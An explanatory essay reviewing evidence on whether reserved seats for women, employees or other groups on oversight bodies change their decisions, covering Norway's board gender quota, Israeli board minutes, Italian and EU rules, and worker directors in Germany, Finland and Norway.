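# Do stakeholder quotas on oversight bodies change the decisions those bodies make?

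## What a stakeholder quota is and how its effect can be measured

An oversight body is a group with authority to approve, block, review or advise on what another organisation does. Examples include company boards of directors, which supervise managers; research ethics boards, which approve or refuse studies on human subjects; state boards that license and discipline doctors; and the boards that a few AI companies have set up to check their own conduct. Many oversight bodies have a stakeholder quota, which is a rule in a law or charter that sets aside a fixed number or share of seats for members of a named group, such as women, employees or people from outside the profession. Each seat set aside this way is a reserved seat.

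People defend stakeholder quotas on several grounds, including fairness and public trust. A common argument is that changing a body's membership will change its decisions. This is a factual claim, and it is easy to confuse with effects that are simpler to observe. A quota can change who sits on the body, who speaks at its meetings and how outsiders view the result without changing any of its decisions.

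### Whom the seats are for

Some quotas are based on identity. A 1992 amendment to India's constitution reserved a third of village council seats for women, and further seats for disadvantaged castes and tribes. Others are based on interest, as when workers elect some of a company's directors or a health authority must include patients. A professional regulator must often include public members, who do not belong to the profession or industry the regulator oversees. Some bodies fill their seats by sortition, in which organisers choose members by lot, usually with targets for age, sex, region and education so that the group resembles the wider population.

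Quota rules differ greatly in how well they predict a new member's views. An employee director has a direct stake in a plant closure and, where the workforce elects directors, answers to voters who can replace them. Knowing that a director is a woman gives little clue to her view of the same closure. An identity quota relies on an average difference in views between groups, which may be large on one question and absent on another. A public member need only lack professional ties and could hold almost any opinion, including a favorable view of the profession.

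The political theorist Hanna Pitkin supplied the usual terms for this gap in 1967, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* describes them. Descriptive representation means that members resemble the group they stand for, while substantive representation means that they advance its interests. Pitkin also distinguished formalistic representation, which concerns how someone gains and can lose the office, and symbolic representation, which concerns whether the represented accept them. A quota by identity guarantees only descriptive representation. Pitkin argued that people should choose representatives for what they do, and that resemblance gives the represented no way to hold a representative to account.

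Pitkin's critics replied that resemblance can still be useful. Anne Phillips argued that members of excluded groups bring overlooked interests onto the agenda. Mansbridge (1999) argued in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* that shared experience improves substantive representation where a group mistrusts outsiders, or where its interests are still "uncrystallized", so that nobody could have written them down in advance as instructions. Mansbridge's later work adds a reason why accountability may matter less than Pitkin supposed: a group has less need to monitor and punish a representative who already wants what the group wants. The group then depends on having picked the right person, and Iris Marion Young pointed out how hard that is when one person represents many. In her example, a Latino representative may speak for straight Latinos at the expense of gay and lesbian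 ones.

### The chain from seat to outcome

For a quota to change what happens in the world, six things have to go right:

1. The rule seats a different person from the one who would otherwise have been there.
2. That person holds different views or has different information.
3. They speak up.
4. Votes shift, whether their own or other members'.
5. The shift is large enough to change the decision.
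6. Someone carries the decision out.

If each requirement held with probability 0.8, independently of the others, all of them would hold only about a quarter of the time.

A quota can fail before the oversight body makes any decisions. A law requiring two women has no effect on a board that already has three. If the organisation being overseen fills the reserved seat, it can look for a sympathetic member of the required group. The quota then does nothing to prevent capture, in which an oversight body comes to serve those it oversees.

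A quota may also have less effect if the members it seats speak less than others. Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012), in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, put 470 people into 94 groups of five and randomly assigned each group's number of women and voting rule. They recorded each participant on a separate audio track while the group decided how to share out money that its members would earn. A lone woman did 13% of the talking under majority rule and 18% when the group had to be unanimous, compared with an equal share of 20%. Members who talked more were also seen by the others as more influential. Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant, in *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, found that interruptions were part of the mechanism. Under majority rule, outnumbered women received more hostile interruptions than supportive ones, and then both they and others saw them as less influential.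 Neither result shows whose preferences won. The 2012 study deliberately excluded that question, so it provides direct evidence about speaking and perceived influence but only indirect evidence about decisions.

In West Bengal, a quota put more women on village councils but few in charge of them. The state reserved a third of council seats for women in 1993, and women's share of councillors rose to 36%. But each council elects its own chief, who is the only full-time member and in practice holds the power. *Women as Policy Makers* (Chattopadhyay and Duflo, 2004) reports that only 196 of 3,324 councils chose a woman as chief. In 1998 the state extended the reservation to the chief's post.

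Chattopadhyay and Duflo also give a compact way to think about influence that is only partial. In their model the policy that emerges is

x = αw + (1 − α)μ′

where w is what the office-holder wants, μ′ is what the local elite wants, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight that the office-holder's wishes carry. If the office-holder wants 90, the elite wants 50 and α is 0.25, the result is 60. As α approaches zero it hardly matters who holds the seat.

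### A worked vote

Suppose a seven-member board decides what score, out of 100, a product must reach on a safety test before it goes on sale. The members' preferred thresholds are 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80, and each member likes a threshold less the further it lies from their own. Under majority rule the board settles on the median, 50, because the four members at 50 and below would vote against anything higher, and the four at 50 and above would vote against anything lower. The member at 50 is pivotal, meaning a change in that one vote would change the decision.

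Now let a quota alter the membership. The right-hand column gives the score a product needs if every member must approve it.

| Change to the board | Majority threshold | Threshold if all must approve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 80 |
| Member at 20 replaced by one at 90 | 60 | 90 |
| Member at 80 replaced by one at 90 | 50 | 90 |
| Member at 20 replaced by one at 55 | 55 | 80 |
| Members at 20 and 30 replaced by two at 90 | 70 | 90 |
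| Two members at 90 added, nobody leaves | 60 | 90 |

Under majority rule, the same newcomer with the same views can move the threshold by ten points or not at all, depending on which member they replace. Quota laws specify who must join the board but usually not who must leave. A newcomer with more extreme views would have no greater effect. Replacing the member at 20 with someone at 100 would also produce a threshold of 60. Enlarging the board dilutes the effect, so it takes two added seats to move the threshold as much as one replacement. Under unanimity, the member at 90 can alone block any product that scores below 90, but cannot get a product approved without the other six members.

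On the nine-member US Supreme Court, which decides by majority rule, a new justice can become the median only if they fall on the opposite side of the old median from the justice they replace, and the median can move no further than the next justice along (Cameron and Kastellec, *Are Supreme Court Nominations a Move-the-Median Game?*, 2016). The political scientists David Cottrell and Charles Shipan give an example in *If Obama appoints Scalia's successor, the Supreme Court will really jump leftward* (Good Authority, 2016). President Obama's first two appointees, Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan, each replaced another liberal-leaning justice. The number of women on the court rose from one to three, but the median justice was still Anthony Kennedy, the swing vote.

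In this example, even a successful quota may be hard to detect in the records. If products' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, raising the threshold from 50 to 60 reverses the decision on one product in ten. A researcher studying thirty decisions would expect three reversals, which are easy to mistake for chance.

Duncan Black's 1948 theorem guarantees that the median position wins when choices differ along a single scale, but Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) note in *Aggregation and Social Choice* that it does not extend to choices that differ in more than one dimension. A board that weighs safety against cost and privacy may have no option that beats all others, and then the order of proposals, or the person who controls it, can determine the outcome. Caplin and Nalebuff show that electorates can still have a stable outcome under certain conditions, but it requires a 64% majority and lies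 at the mean voter's favourite point. Every member's position affects the mean, so replacing the member at 80 with one at 90 would raise the seven-member board's mean from 50 to about 51.4 but leave its median unchanged.

### What the vote count leaves out

The arithmetic treats preferences as fixed, but discussion is partly meant to change them. A patient who explains that a trial's clinic visits clash with dialysis may change six votes without being pivotal by the table's measure. How often this happens seems to depend on the voting rule. Karpowitz and colleagues cite research in which minorities in small groups rarely persuaded majorities, and a study of mock juries whose members changed their minds more during discussion when the verdict had to be unanimous. A unanimity rule can also press a minority to give way at the end, so a newcomer may talk more without getting more of what they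 want.

A quota can influence companies before the board votes. A company that expects the new member to object may redesign its product or hold it back. The board's approval rate then stays flat or even rises, because the weakest applications are never submitted. Anyone who studied only the votes would conclude that the quota had no effect.

Other people's reactions can also cancel out a new member's influence. Bulkley, Myles and Pearson (2000), in *On the Membership of Decision-Making Committees*, model a committee whose members come from both extremes of opinion. The two camps balance each other, so the decision is moderate, but the members waste a good deal of time reaching it. Reserving a seat for one side may likewise prompt the other to send someone tougher. Clayton, O'Brien and Piscopo (2025), in *Electoral Gender Quotas and Democratic Legitimacy*, collect cases of more personal backlash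 in legislatures, where colleagues dismissed Argentine congresswomen as "quota women" and Tanzanian MPs in reserved seats felt second-class.

So members away from the median may matter more or less than the table implies. Cameron and Kastellec studied 46 Supreme Court nominations from 1937 to 2010 and found that presidents and senators did not behave as if only the median justice counted. That may be because other justices have influence, but politicians playing to their supporters would explain it just as well.

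### Isolating the effect

Comparing bodies that have many members of a group with bodies that have few is misleading. Chattopadhyay and Duflo give the example of a study that found less corruption in countries with more women in parliament. Women may be less corrupt, or less corrupt countries may be more willing to elect them. Similarly, a firm that voluntarily appoints a worker to its board probably already treated its workers differently from other firms.

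They also warn that even a perfect estimate of what women do in office would not measure the effect of a quota, because the quota also changes the election. It may bring in more newcomers, or people who do not expect re-election, so a change in decisions could come from inexperience and have nothing to do with sex. The combined effect is the relevant figure for deciding whether to adopt a quota, but explaining why a quota worked requires separating the effects of each change.

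Researchers therefore look for natural experiments, in which a law, lottery or cutoff changes a body's membership for reasons unrelated to its decisions. Lotteries are best at isolating the effect of membership. Officials in India listed village councils by an old serial number and reserved every third chief's post for a woman, so reserved and unreserved councils should be alike in other respects, on average.

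When a reform is staggered, reaching some places before others, researchers can compare changes in the places it has reached with changes over the same years in those it hasn't. The economist David Card studied the minimum wage this way, according to IndiaSpend's *Explained*, by comparing jobs in New Jersey, which had passed a new law, with jobs in neighbouring Pennsylvania, which had not. Researchers can apply the same method to Norway's boardroom quota, which at first covered public limited companies but not most private ones. The method assumes that both groups would have changed in parallel without the law, which is doubtful if a legislature adopted the quota because opinion was already shifting.

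If a quota law applies only to firms with at least 500 employees, researchers can estimate its effect by comparing firms just above the cutoff with firms just below it, since a firm with 510 employees is much like one with 490. The comparison is unreliable if firms stop hiring at 499 to avoid the law, and it provides little evidence about firms with 50,000 employees.

All three designs can show that decisions changed without showing how. Coding the minutes can help explain this. Researchers read transcripts or records of meetings and note who raised each point, who answered and whether the text changed afterwards. This can identify the step between quota and decision at which the effect was lost. Coded minutes alone are weak evidence of cause, because nobody knows what the same meeting would have done with a different member in the seat, and because secretaries leave things out.

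### Changed, better, more legitimate

If a study establishes that a quota moved the threshold from 50 to 60, whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, because the stricter board blocks more of the dangerous products but also more of the harmless ones. Even judging only whether the reserved group gained requires a way to measure its interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that theorists have no agreed, measurable account of a group's interests, so political scientists tend to use the preferences people express instead. Chattopadhyay and Duflo did this by comparing what councils built with what women and men had formally requested.

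A quota can change how legitimate people consider a decision even when the decision stays the same. Clayton and colleagues gave people in 12 democracies a short fictional news story about an eight-member city council. In every version the council voted for compulsory workplace training, on either sexual harassment or the mistreatment of farm animals. The council was made up of eight men, four women and four men, or four women and four men elected under a quota that required parties to run equal numbers of each. When the training concerned sexual harassment, respondents rated the quota-elected council's decision 0.23 standard deviations more favourably than the all-male council's, and its procedure 0.74 standard deviations more favourably. Mentioning the quota lowered the balanced council's ratings by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. The procedural figure is probably too high, because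 one of the three questions used to measure it had respondents think about the council's gender composition before judging fairness.

*All Male Panels?* (2019), an earlier survey experiment by the same three researchers, found that Americans also saw decisions against women's interests as more legitimate when women made up half the panel. A quota could therefore make it easier for a body to make decisions opposed by the group with reserved seats.

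## Women on company boards: Norway's quota and the laws that followed

Norway was the first country to set a binding quota for women on company boards, and researchers have studied its law more than any other. The law covers public limited companies, the legal form a Norwegian firm must take to list on the Oslo stock exchange. The quota applies only to directors whom shareholders elect, not to those whom employees elect, who may make up as much as a third of the board.

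Eckbo, Nygaard and Thorburn (2022), in *Valuation Effects of Norway's Board Gender-Quota Law Revisited*, trace how the law came about. In February 2002 the minister of trade and industry, Ansgar Gabrielsen, told a tabloid that he supported a quota, against his own party's policy. The cabinet proposed a law two weeks later and sent it to parliament in June 2003. Parliament passed it that December, but the quota would lapse if companies complied voluntarily by 2005. Women held only 15% of seats by then, so on 9 December 2005 a new government made the quota compulsory. Companies had two years to comply, and the ultimate penalty was forced liquidation. All had complied by April 2008.

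The required share is about 40%, but it varies with the size of the board. A board of four or five needs two women, a board of six to eight needs three, and a board of nine needs four. A company with four directors could therefore add a fifth and keep three men instead of two, while a company with six could shrink to five and appoint two women instead of three. Many companies seem to have chosen five seats for this reason. Between 2001 and 2008, the share of boards with exactly five shareholder-elected directors rose from 26% to 43%. The average board size stayed at five, so companies mostly made room for women by replacing men.

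The law left the choice of directors to shareholders. In a typical listed company the largest shareholder owned 35% of the stock, so the owner who had picked the old directors often picked the new ones too, and could choose like-minded women.

Few companies seem to have avoided the quota. Eckbo and colleagues found that no listed company left the exchange except through a takeover or bankruptcy. Among unlisted public companies, 156 converted to private status between 2002 and 2009. Their reasons are unknown, but the companies furthest from compliance in a given year were not significantly more likely to convert. By 2028, according to Eckbo and Ødegaard (2025), in *Director informativeness following board gender balancing*, the quota will also cover private limited companies with at least 30 employees or sales above 50 million kroner (about $5 million), so companies of that size will no longer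 be able to avoid it by converting.

### The dispute over firm value

Much of the early research was about whether the quota cost shareholders money, which is only indirect evidence about boards' decisions. A share price reflects what investors expect from all of a board's future decisions together, so a large fall would suggest that investors expected worse decisions but wouldn't show which ones.

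Ahern and Dittmar (2012), in *The Changing of the Boards*, reported large losses. They used an event study to measure how far share prices moved around Gabrielsen's interview beyond what the wider market explained. For 94 listed companies, they took the return over five trading days, from the Wednesday before the interview appeared on a Friday to the Tuesday after, and subtracted the return of American companies in the same industry. The average company lost 2.57% by this measure, and companies with all-male boards did 3.52 percentage points worse than the rest.

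Eckbo and colleagues repeated the analysis on the same 94 companies and at first got much the same answer. But they noticed that Gabrielsen had withdrawn his support the next day, a Saturday, and that Norway's main business daily had reported the retraction. Share prices could not respond until Monday, which was also inside the five-day window. Prices did not move significantly on the Friday, when a quota became more likely, but fell by 1.99% on the Monday, after it became less likely. Taken at face value, this would mean that investors were sorry to lose the quota.

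Eckbo and colleagues don't go that far, because the Monday result has a statistical flaw that runs through the whole original analysis. Ahern and Dittmar treated the 94 companies as independent pieces of evidence. Share prices in one country tend to move together, though, and a change in the oil price that week could have pushed down dozens of Norwegian companies at once. If every pair of companies has a correlation of ρ, then assuming independence makes the standard error of the average return (its margin of uncertainty) too small by a factor of

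√(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where N is the number of companies. With 94 companies and a correlation of 0.10, which is typical for Oslo, the factor is 3.2. The 94 companies then carry about as much information as nine independent ones. Once Eckbo and colleagues allowed for this, neither the five-day fall nor the Monday fall was statistically distinguishable from zero.

They then tested four later announcements that made the quota more likely. Share prices moved significantly on only one of those dates, 8 March 2002, when they rose. Parliament approved a multi-billion-dollar gas project in the Barents Sea that same day, and shares in foreign oil companies listed in Oslo, which the quota did not cover, rose by a similar amount.

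Ahern and Dittmar also estimated the quota's effect on Tobin's Q, the ratio of a company's market value to the value of its assets. They reasoned that companies with few women directors in 2002 would have to change their boards most, so if those companies later lost more value than others, the quota was the likely cause. They put the loss for companies with all-male boards at 20% or more.

But companies with few women on their boards in 2002 were also smaller, and Eckbo and colleagues got a similar result when they sorted companies by 2002 sales instead. The loss also appeared only in 2008, during the financial crisis. Five companies in the sample were under government control. Four of them had already met the quota in 2002, and their access to capital helped them through the crisis. Without those five, the effect is no longer statistically significant. The year 2002 was also a poor baseline,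 because 29% of listed companies had moved towards compliance at their shareholder meetings that spring. Measuring boards in 2001 instead cuts the estimate by almost two-thirds and leaves it insignificant.

This is a convincing case that the evidence for large losses was unsound, but a weaker case that the quota caused no losses. The corrected estimate for the five days is still a fall of 2.2%, but the correction widened the uncertainty around it, and the range now includes both zero and a loss of several percent. Longer-run returns help the argument for no effect. From February 2002 to April 2008, shares in companies that had started with all-male boards did about as well as the others, after adjusting for risk.

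### Layoffs and labour costs

Even if the quota did not change share prices, it may have changed boards' decisions, because different decisions can be worth the same to shareholders. In *A Female Style in Corporate Leadership?*, Matsa and Miller (2012) looked at what companies did. They matched each of 104 listed Norwegian companies to similar companies in three groups outside the quota: unlisted companies in Norway, listed companies elsewhere in Scandinavia, and unlisted companies elsewhere in Scandinavia. They matched on industry, assets, workforce and operating profit in 2006.

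The main estimate is a triple difference. It takes the change at listed Norwegian companies after 2006, subtracts the change at unlisted Norwegian companies, and then subtracts the same difference for the other countries. If employment at listed companies fell by 2 points relative to unlisted ones in Norway, but by 10 points elsewhere, the estimated effect of the quota would be a gain of 8 points. This method removes anything that affected all Norwegian companies, or all listed companies, equally.

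Most of what Matsa and Miller measured did not change. Revenues, non-labour costs, mergers and joint ventures followed much the same course with and without the quota. Labour costs, however, rose by 4.1% of assets relative to the comparison companies, and operating profits fell by the same amount. The cause seems to have been fewer layoffs:

| Workforce falls in a year by more than | How often this happened in the sample | Estimated effect of the quota |
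|---|---|---|
| 1% | 32% of company-years | 25 points less often |
| 3% | 25% of company-years | 20 points less often |
| 5% | 20% of company-years | 13 points less often |

The quota had no clear effect on how often companies expanded, so companies appear to have kept workers they would otherwise have let go. The effects were largest at companies that had no women on their boards in 2006. Matsa and Miller found no sign that listed Norwegian companies had begun to diverge from the others before the quota became compulsory.

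The main estimate for total employment is a relative gain of 36%, or about 110 jobs at the median company. That is hard to believe for a reform that added roughly one woman to the average board. Matsa and Miller acknowledge that a few extreme cases inflate the estimate. Methods that give outliers less weight put the gain between about 12% and 27%, which is still large.

The timing is a more serious worry, because the financial crisis came in the years after the quota. Eckbo and colleagues added unlisted public companies to the comparison and extended it to 2013. The fall in profits then appeared only in 2008, and they suspect that the crisis affected the two groups of companies differently. Miller replied in 2018 that the pattern fits the original explanation, because companies that keep workers in a recession earn less at the time and recover faster afterwards. Profits would dip in 2008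 under either explanation, so the profit figures don't distinguish between them. The layoff figures are somewhat better evidence for Matsa and Miller's explanation. For the crisis to account for those figures, it would have to have changed the gap between listed and unlisted companies in Norway in a way that it did not elsewhere in the region, and Matsa and Miller found no such pattern in the previous global recession.

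It is less clear how two women on a board of five could have had this effect. They may have allied with employee directors. On a board with five shareholder-elected members and two employee members, two women and the two employees have four of the seven votes. Matsa and Miller could not test this because they worked from company accounts and had no record of votes. They did find signs that the new boards had their effect partly by choosing executives who shared their outlook.

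### Whether women directors differ from the men they replaced

Experiments find that women are on average more altruistic than men and give more weight to the long term. A common objection to the idea that women would therefore change board decisions is that directors are not typical men and women. A woman who has risen through business for thirty years may have been promoted because she thought like her male colleagues, or may have come to think like them along the way.

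The economists Renée Adams and Patricia Funk tested this in 2012 with a survey of directors in Sweden. As in the general population, the women cared less about power than the men did and more about the welfare of others. But they were also slightly more willing to take risks, the reverse of the usual difference. The objection is therefore partly right, because differences in the general population are a poor guide to differences in the boardroom. A legislature that expected a quota to make companies more cautious could make them less so.

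Matsa and Miller's results fit this mixed picture. Layoffs changed but mergers and joint ventures did not, as we would expect if women directors differed from men on only some decisions. Surveys of business people had already found that men and women disagree about layoffs.

A rival explanation is that the new directors were inexperienced and let costs rise. Bertrand, Black and colleagues, in *Breaking the Glass Ceiling*, found that the women who joined after the reform were better qualified than the women who served before it. Eckbo and colleagues found that the share of directors with experience of running a large company stayed at about 17%. Layoffs also fell at companies whose boards were older and more experienced. If the boards had become generally lax, one would expect other costs to have risen, but they did not.

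Eckbo and Ødegaard tested whether women on the new boards were as well informed as the men. Norwegian directors and senior managers must report trades in their own company's shares within a day. If investors think a buyer knows something they don't, the price rises. Before 2008, purchases by women had no measurable effect on the share price in the days around the trade. From 2008 on, women's purchases raised the price by about 0.15%, the same as men's. When share prices collapsed in the financial crisis, women and men also increased their buying to a similar degree.

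This measures what investors believed about the women, which may differ from what the women knew. The earlier figure is also based on few purchases by women, who made only 7% of such purchases before 2008. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies appointed women and then kept information from them. It provides little evidence about the women's influence, because a well-informed director can vote with everyone else.

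### Minutes from Israeli boardrooms

Norwegian accounts show what companies did, but not what happened in their board meetings. *Gender and Board Activeness* (Schwartz-Ziv, 2017) uses detailed minutes from 11 companies in which the Israeli government holds a large stake. Since 1993, Israeli law has required the boards of companies with majority government ownership to give "appropriate representation to women". The law sets no number, but a committee checks appointments, and women held 34% of the seats at government business companies in the 2000s. Ministers choose the directors, and the law requires the companies to operate on business grounds.

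Schwartz-Ziv read a year of minutes from each company and coded every item discussed, including 1,313 at full board meetings. For each item, she noted whether the board asked for more information and whether it took an initiative, which meant doing more than approving what managers proposed. A board might revise the terms of a lease, for example, or write its own alternative policy. Boards asked for more information or took an initiative on 12.4% of items.

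The share of items on which boards acted was 9.8 percentage points higher when at least three women and at least three men attended, after allowing for the company, the topic and the number of directors present. This is an increase of 79% over the average. The women in particular were more active when at least three of them attended. Without these adjustments, boards acted on 10 to 11% of items when two or fewer women attended, 17% when three did, and 13% when four or more did. The share of women attending, by itself, had no significant relationship with activity.

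Directors may have attended in greater numbers when they expected an important meeting, which would produce the same pattern. To address this, Schwartz-Ziv used the fact that directors earned $200 to $300 for each meeting they attended, so they had more reason to come on days when they also had a committee meeting. Boards were still more active when attendance was higher for this reason. The method works only if committee meetings did not cluster on days with difficult agendas, and a busy company might well schedule them that way.

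Schwartz-Ziv also found that, among all 34 government business companies from 2000 to 2009, those with weak finances were more likely to replace their chief executive if the board had at least three directors of each sex. Mixed boards may have been tougher on failure, or a minister who was unhappy with a company may have changed the board and wanted a new chief executive as well. No deadline like Norway's forced these boards to change at a particular time, so the Israeli evidence is much better for describing what mixed boards do than for showing that their composition was the cause.

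### Family leave and the position of other women

If women directors advance women's interests, the effect should be easiest to see in how companies treat their female employees. In *Corporate Board Quotas and Gender Equality Policies in the Workplace*, Latura and Weeks (2022) compared large listed companies in Italy with similar ones in Greece. A 2011 Italian law required listed companies to give women a fifth of board seats from 2012 and a third from 2013, while Greece had no such law for private companies at the time. Latura and Weeks counted words and phrases about women's leadership, the pay gap, family care and sexual harassment in 962 annual and sustainability reports from 2007 to 2017.

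Attention to these subjects rose by nearly 50% in Italy relative to Greece, with the largest gain in family care and none in harassment. But a typical Italian report only went from about 10 relevant terms to 15, which might be one extra paragraph. Latura and Weeks therefore read a selection of the reports and found that some of the new text described real programmes. Telecom Italia, for instance, reported more subsidised childcare and a pilot scheme to help new mothers return to work.

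The increase began in 2011, after parliament passed the law but before the share of women on boards rose. Attention also increased by roughly the same amount at companies that later added many women as at those that added few. Much of the effect therefore seems to have come from the law itself, perhaps because it made managers think about the subject or fear further regulation. The new directors appear to have had a small additional effect later.

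Studies that follow the employees themselves have found little evidence that they benefit. Maida and Weber (2025), in *Do gender board quotas matter for working mothers?*, examined a quota at Italian state-owned companies and found no significant effect on how many women took maternity leave, how many stayed with the company after having a child, how much parental leave employees used, or how much pay mothers lost. In Norway, Bertrand and colleagues found that the earnings gap between men and women on the boards narrowed, but found no robust evidence that other women at the same companies gained.

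These results can all be true. Maida and Weber studied different companies from Latura and Weeks, and a listed company can open a nursery and describe it in its report even if too few mothers use it to change the averages. But a company's own report is weak evidence that its employees are better off, and the two studies with employment data found little sign that they were. The Norwegian boards that apparently protected jobs in general did not noticeably improve the careers of the women in those jobs.

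### California and the European Union

Latura and Weeks count 13 countries that had passed a board quota for listed companies by 2020. The required minimum ranges from one woman in India to 40% women in France, Iceland, Spain and, since 2020, Italy. Penalties seem to improve compliance. In 2019 women held 45% of seats on the boards of listed companies in Norway, 44% in France and 36% in Italy, all of which punish companies that fall short.

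California's Senate Bill 826, passed in 2018, required listed companies with headquarters in the state to have at least one woman on the board by the end of 2019. By the end of 2021, boards of five needed two women and boards of six or more needed three. *Do Board Gender Quotas Affect Firm Value?* (Greene, Intintoli and Kahle, 2020) used the law to study share prices, the cost of compliance and changes in board membership, none of which shows whether boards made different decisions. In May 2022 a Los Angeles trial court struck the law down for violating the equal protection clause of the state constitution. The full requirement had applied for less than five months, too short a time to look for effects on decisions such as layoffs.

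In 2022 the European Union adopted a directive that set large listed companies a target for 30 June 2026. By then the under-represented sex, usually women, should hold 40% of non-executive seats or 33% of all board seats. The directive is milder than Norway's law. A company that misses the target must choose directors by clear criteria set in advance and, between equally qualified candidates, generally prefer the one from the under-represented sex. Countries that already had effective rules could keep them instead, so boards in France or Italy had little reason to change.

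Any effects of the directive should therefore appear mainly in countries that had few women on boards and no strong national law. They will also be harder to isolate than the effects of Norway's quota, because governments could choose how to apply the directive and companies had more than three years' warning. Most annual accounts for 2026 will come out in 2027, and a comparison like Matsa and Miller's would need several years of accounts.

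## Workers on company boards: Germany, Finland and Norway

Codetermination gives employees the legal right to elect some of their company's directors, whereas Norway's gender quota let shareholders choose which women joined the board. Employee-elected directors have a direct stake in pay and jobs and answer to their colleagues, so any effect of reserved seats on decisions should be easier to find here than with most quotas.

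Germany has the best-known system. A German stock corporation has two boards. The executive board runs the business day to day, while the supervisory board appoints and monitors the executives, sets their pay and can dismiss them. Many company charters also require the supervisory board's approval for investments above a certain size. The supervisory board does not set workers' wages, but it often has a say in whether the company joins an employers' association, which would bind the company to the pay agreements the association negotiates with unions.

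Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2020), in *Labor in the Boardroom*, describe how the workers' share of seats depends on the company:

| Type of company | Workers' share of supervisory board seats | Year of law |
|---|---|---|
| Coal, mining and steel, over 1,000 employees | Half | 1951 |
| Other industries, 501 to 2,000 employees | One third | 1952 |
| Other industries, over 2,000 employees | Half, but the chair breaks ties | 1976 |

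The chair in the last row almost always comes from the shareholders' side, so economists call the arrangement near-parity. If a board of twelve splits six to six, the shareholders win with the chair's extra vote. The six worker directors therefore need at least one shareholder director to vote with them. If workers held only a third of the seats, their four directors would need three. Near-parity thus gives workers far more leverage than a one-third share when shareholder directors disagree, but workers still cannot win a vote when those directors are united.

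### The 1994 reform

In 1979 the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling predicted that workers with power over a company would begin "eating it up", turning its assets into income for themselves until nobody would invest in it. Economists call the underlying mechanism hold-up. Suppose a machine costs 100, adds 120 to output and cannot be resold. If workers can bargain for a quarter of the added output after the company buys the machine, they get 30 and the owners keep 90. Owners who expect this won't buy the machine, because they would get back less than it costs.

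Jäger and colleagues use a standard wage equation to show why this complicates any study of pay:

w = b + φS/L

Here w is the wage, b is what a worker could get elsewhere, S is the surplus that workers and owners have to divide, L is the number of workers and φ is the workers' share of the surplus. Board seats might raise the workers' share φ while the fall in investment shrinks the surplus S. Wages could then stay the same even though the seats had large effects, so a study has to measure investment too.

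Until 1994, German stock corporations had to give workers a third of supervisory board seats however few people they employed, with a narrow exception for family-owned companies. The governing parties wanted to abolish the rule for companies with up to 500 employees, but the opposition, which controlled the upper house, wanted to keep it. In late May 1994 they compromised and agreed to abolish it only for new companies. Stock corporations founded before 10 August 1994 must keep their worker directors permanently, while later ones have none unless they grow past 500 employees.

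Jäger and colleagues compared stock corporations founded in the two years before the cutoff with those founded in the two years after. Founders had little time to plan around the reform, and the number of new companies did not jump at the cutoff. To remove any effect of company age, they also subtracted the difference between older and younger limited liability companies, whose rules had not changed. The reform clearly reduced worker representation on boards. At listed companies with fewer than 500 employees, workers held 29.9% of seats if the company dated from before 1994 and 3.0% if it was newer.

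Worker directors had no detectable effect on wages. The main estimates, which adjust for differences in who worked where, show a gain of 0.4% to 1.1% and rule out a gain of more than about 4%. By comparison, American union members earn 10 to 20% more than similar workers outside unions. Pay differences within companies did not narrow, and workers did not capture more of the surplus. A company with 10% higher output per worker paid about 0.7% more, with or without worker directors.

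Investment did not fall either. Companies with worker directors had roughly 55 to 80% more fixed assets (such as buildings, machines and patents) per worker. These estimates are very imprecise, and they are statistically significant at the 5% level only when companies are compared within industries. They are good evidence that investment did not fall by much, but only weak evidence that it rose by a lot.

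The evidence that companies with worker directors outsource less has not held up. In an earlier draft, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2019) reported that the share of sales produced in-house was 16 percentage points higher at these companies, against a base of 43%. In the later version, which uses a smaller sample covering fewer years, the effect is closer to zero and no longer statistically significant.

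According to the draft, worker seats also raised women's share of supervisory board seats by 15 percentage points. The German mandate therefore changed board membership in more ways than the law required, but it did not change pay. *The Importance of Co-determination for Gender Diversity in the Boardroom*, by Kunze and Scharfenkamp, reports that in Norway, boards with employee directors recruited fewer women than other boards while the gender quota was being introduced.

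Most of these companies had fewer than 500 employees, and few were listed on a stock exchange. The results are therefore most informative about small companies where workers hold one-third of the board seats, and are a much weaker guide to the near-parity boards of Germany's largest companies.

### Finland, Norway and France

Finland gave workers a right to representation in 1991, in companies with at least 150 employees, and let each company negotiate the form. If talks fail, workers can claim 20% of the seats on either the board or the management group, and the employer chooses which. Representatives in these seats have no say over executives' appointments or pay, or over the workforce's wages. In a 1992 survey, the most common arrangement was a place on the management team, where fewer than 2% of worker representatives could vote. According to VoxEU's *Worker representation, worker welfare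 and firm performance*, about 15% of covered companies use the statutory seats, and another 40% negotiate something else, such as an advisory panel.

The Finnish reform is thus mostly a test of what workers gain from attending meetings without a vote. *Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2024) compared companies that had at least 150 employees in 1988 with somewhat smaller ones, before and after the law. Output per worker rose by about 7% relative to the smaller companies. Wages rose by about 2%, a result at the edge of statistical significance, and profit margins did not change. The share of workers who left each year for unemployment or other non-employment fell by about 2 percentage points, or 14%.

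That last result is surprising, because the representatives had no formal role in layoffs. Harju and colleagues surveyed 111 of them in 2020, and fewer than 5% thought they could affect strategic decisions about production, outsourcing or investment. One said, "we can't make any decisions, everything comes already decided". But avoiding layoffs was among their most common goals, and access to information may have helped them do it. Workers who can't see the accounts may not believe a manager who says the firm is in trouble, and may refuse a pay freeze that would have saved jobs. A representative who has seen the figures can tell them whether the trouble is real.

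The timing is a reason for some caution, because Finnish unemployment rose from 3.5% to about 16.5% in the early 1990s and larger companies may have come through the recession differently from smaller ones. The fall in job losses also appears when companies are compared within the same industry, which makes that explanation less likely. The effect may still appear only in a deep recession, when many jobs are at risk.

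In Norway, worker directors have full votes on a company's only board, which hires the chief executive and is closer to daily operations than a German supervisory board. Employees can demand one seat once a company has 30 employees, and up to a third of the board once it has 50. Blandhol, Mogstad and colleagues (2020), in *Do Employees Benefit from Worker Representation on Corporate Boards?*, found that people at companies with worker directors earned about 16% more per hour than people elsewhere. Most of that gap came from other differences between the workers and companies. People who moved to a company with worker directors still gained about 4% relative to former colleagues who moved to one without. But companies with worker directors are larger and more unionised, and the gain disappeared once Blandhol and colleagues accounted for this.

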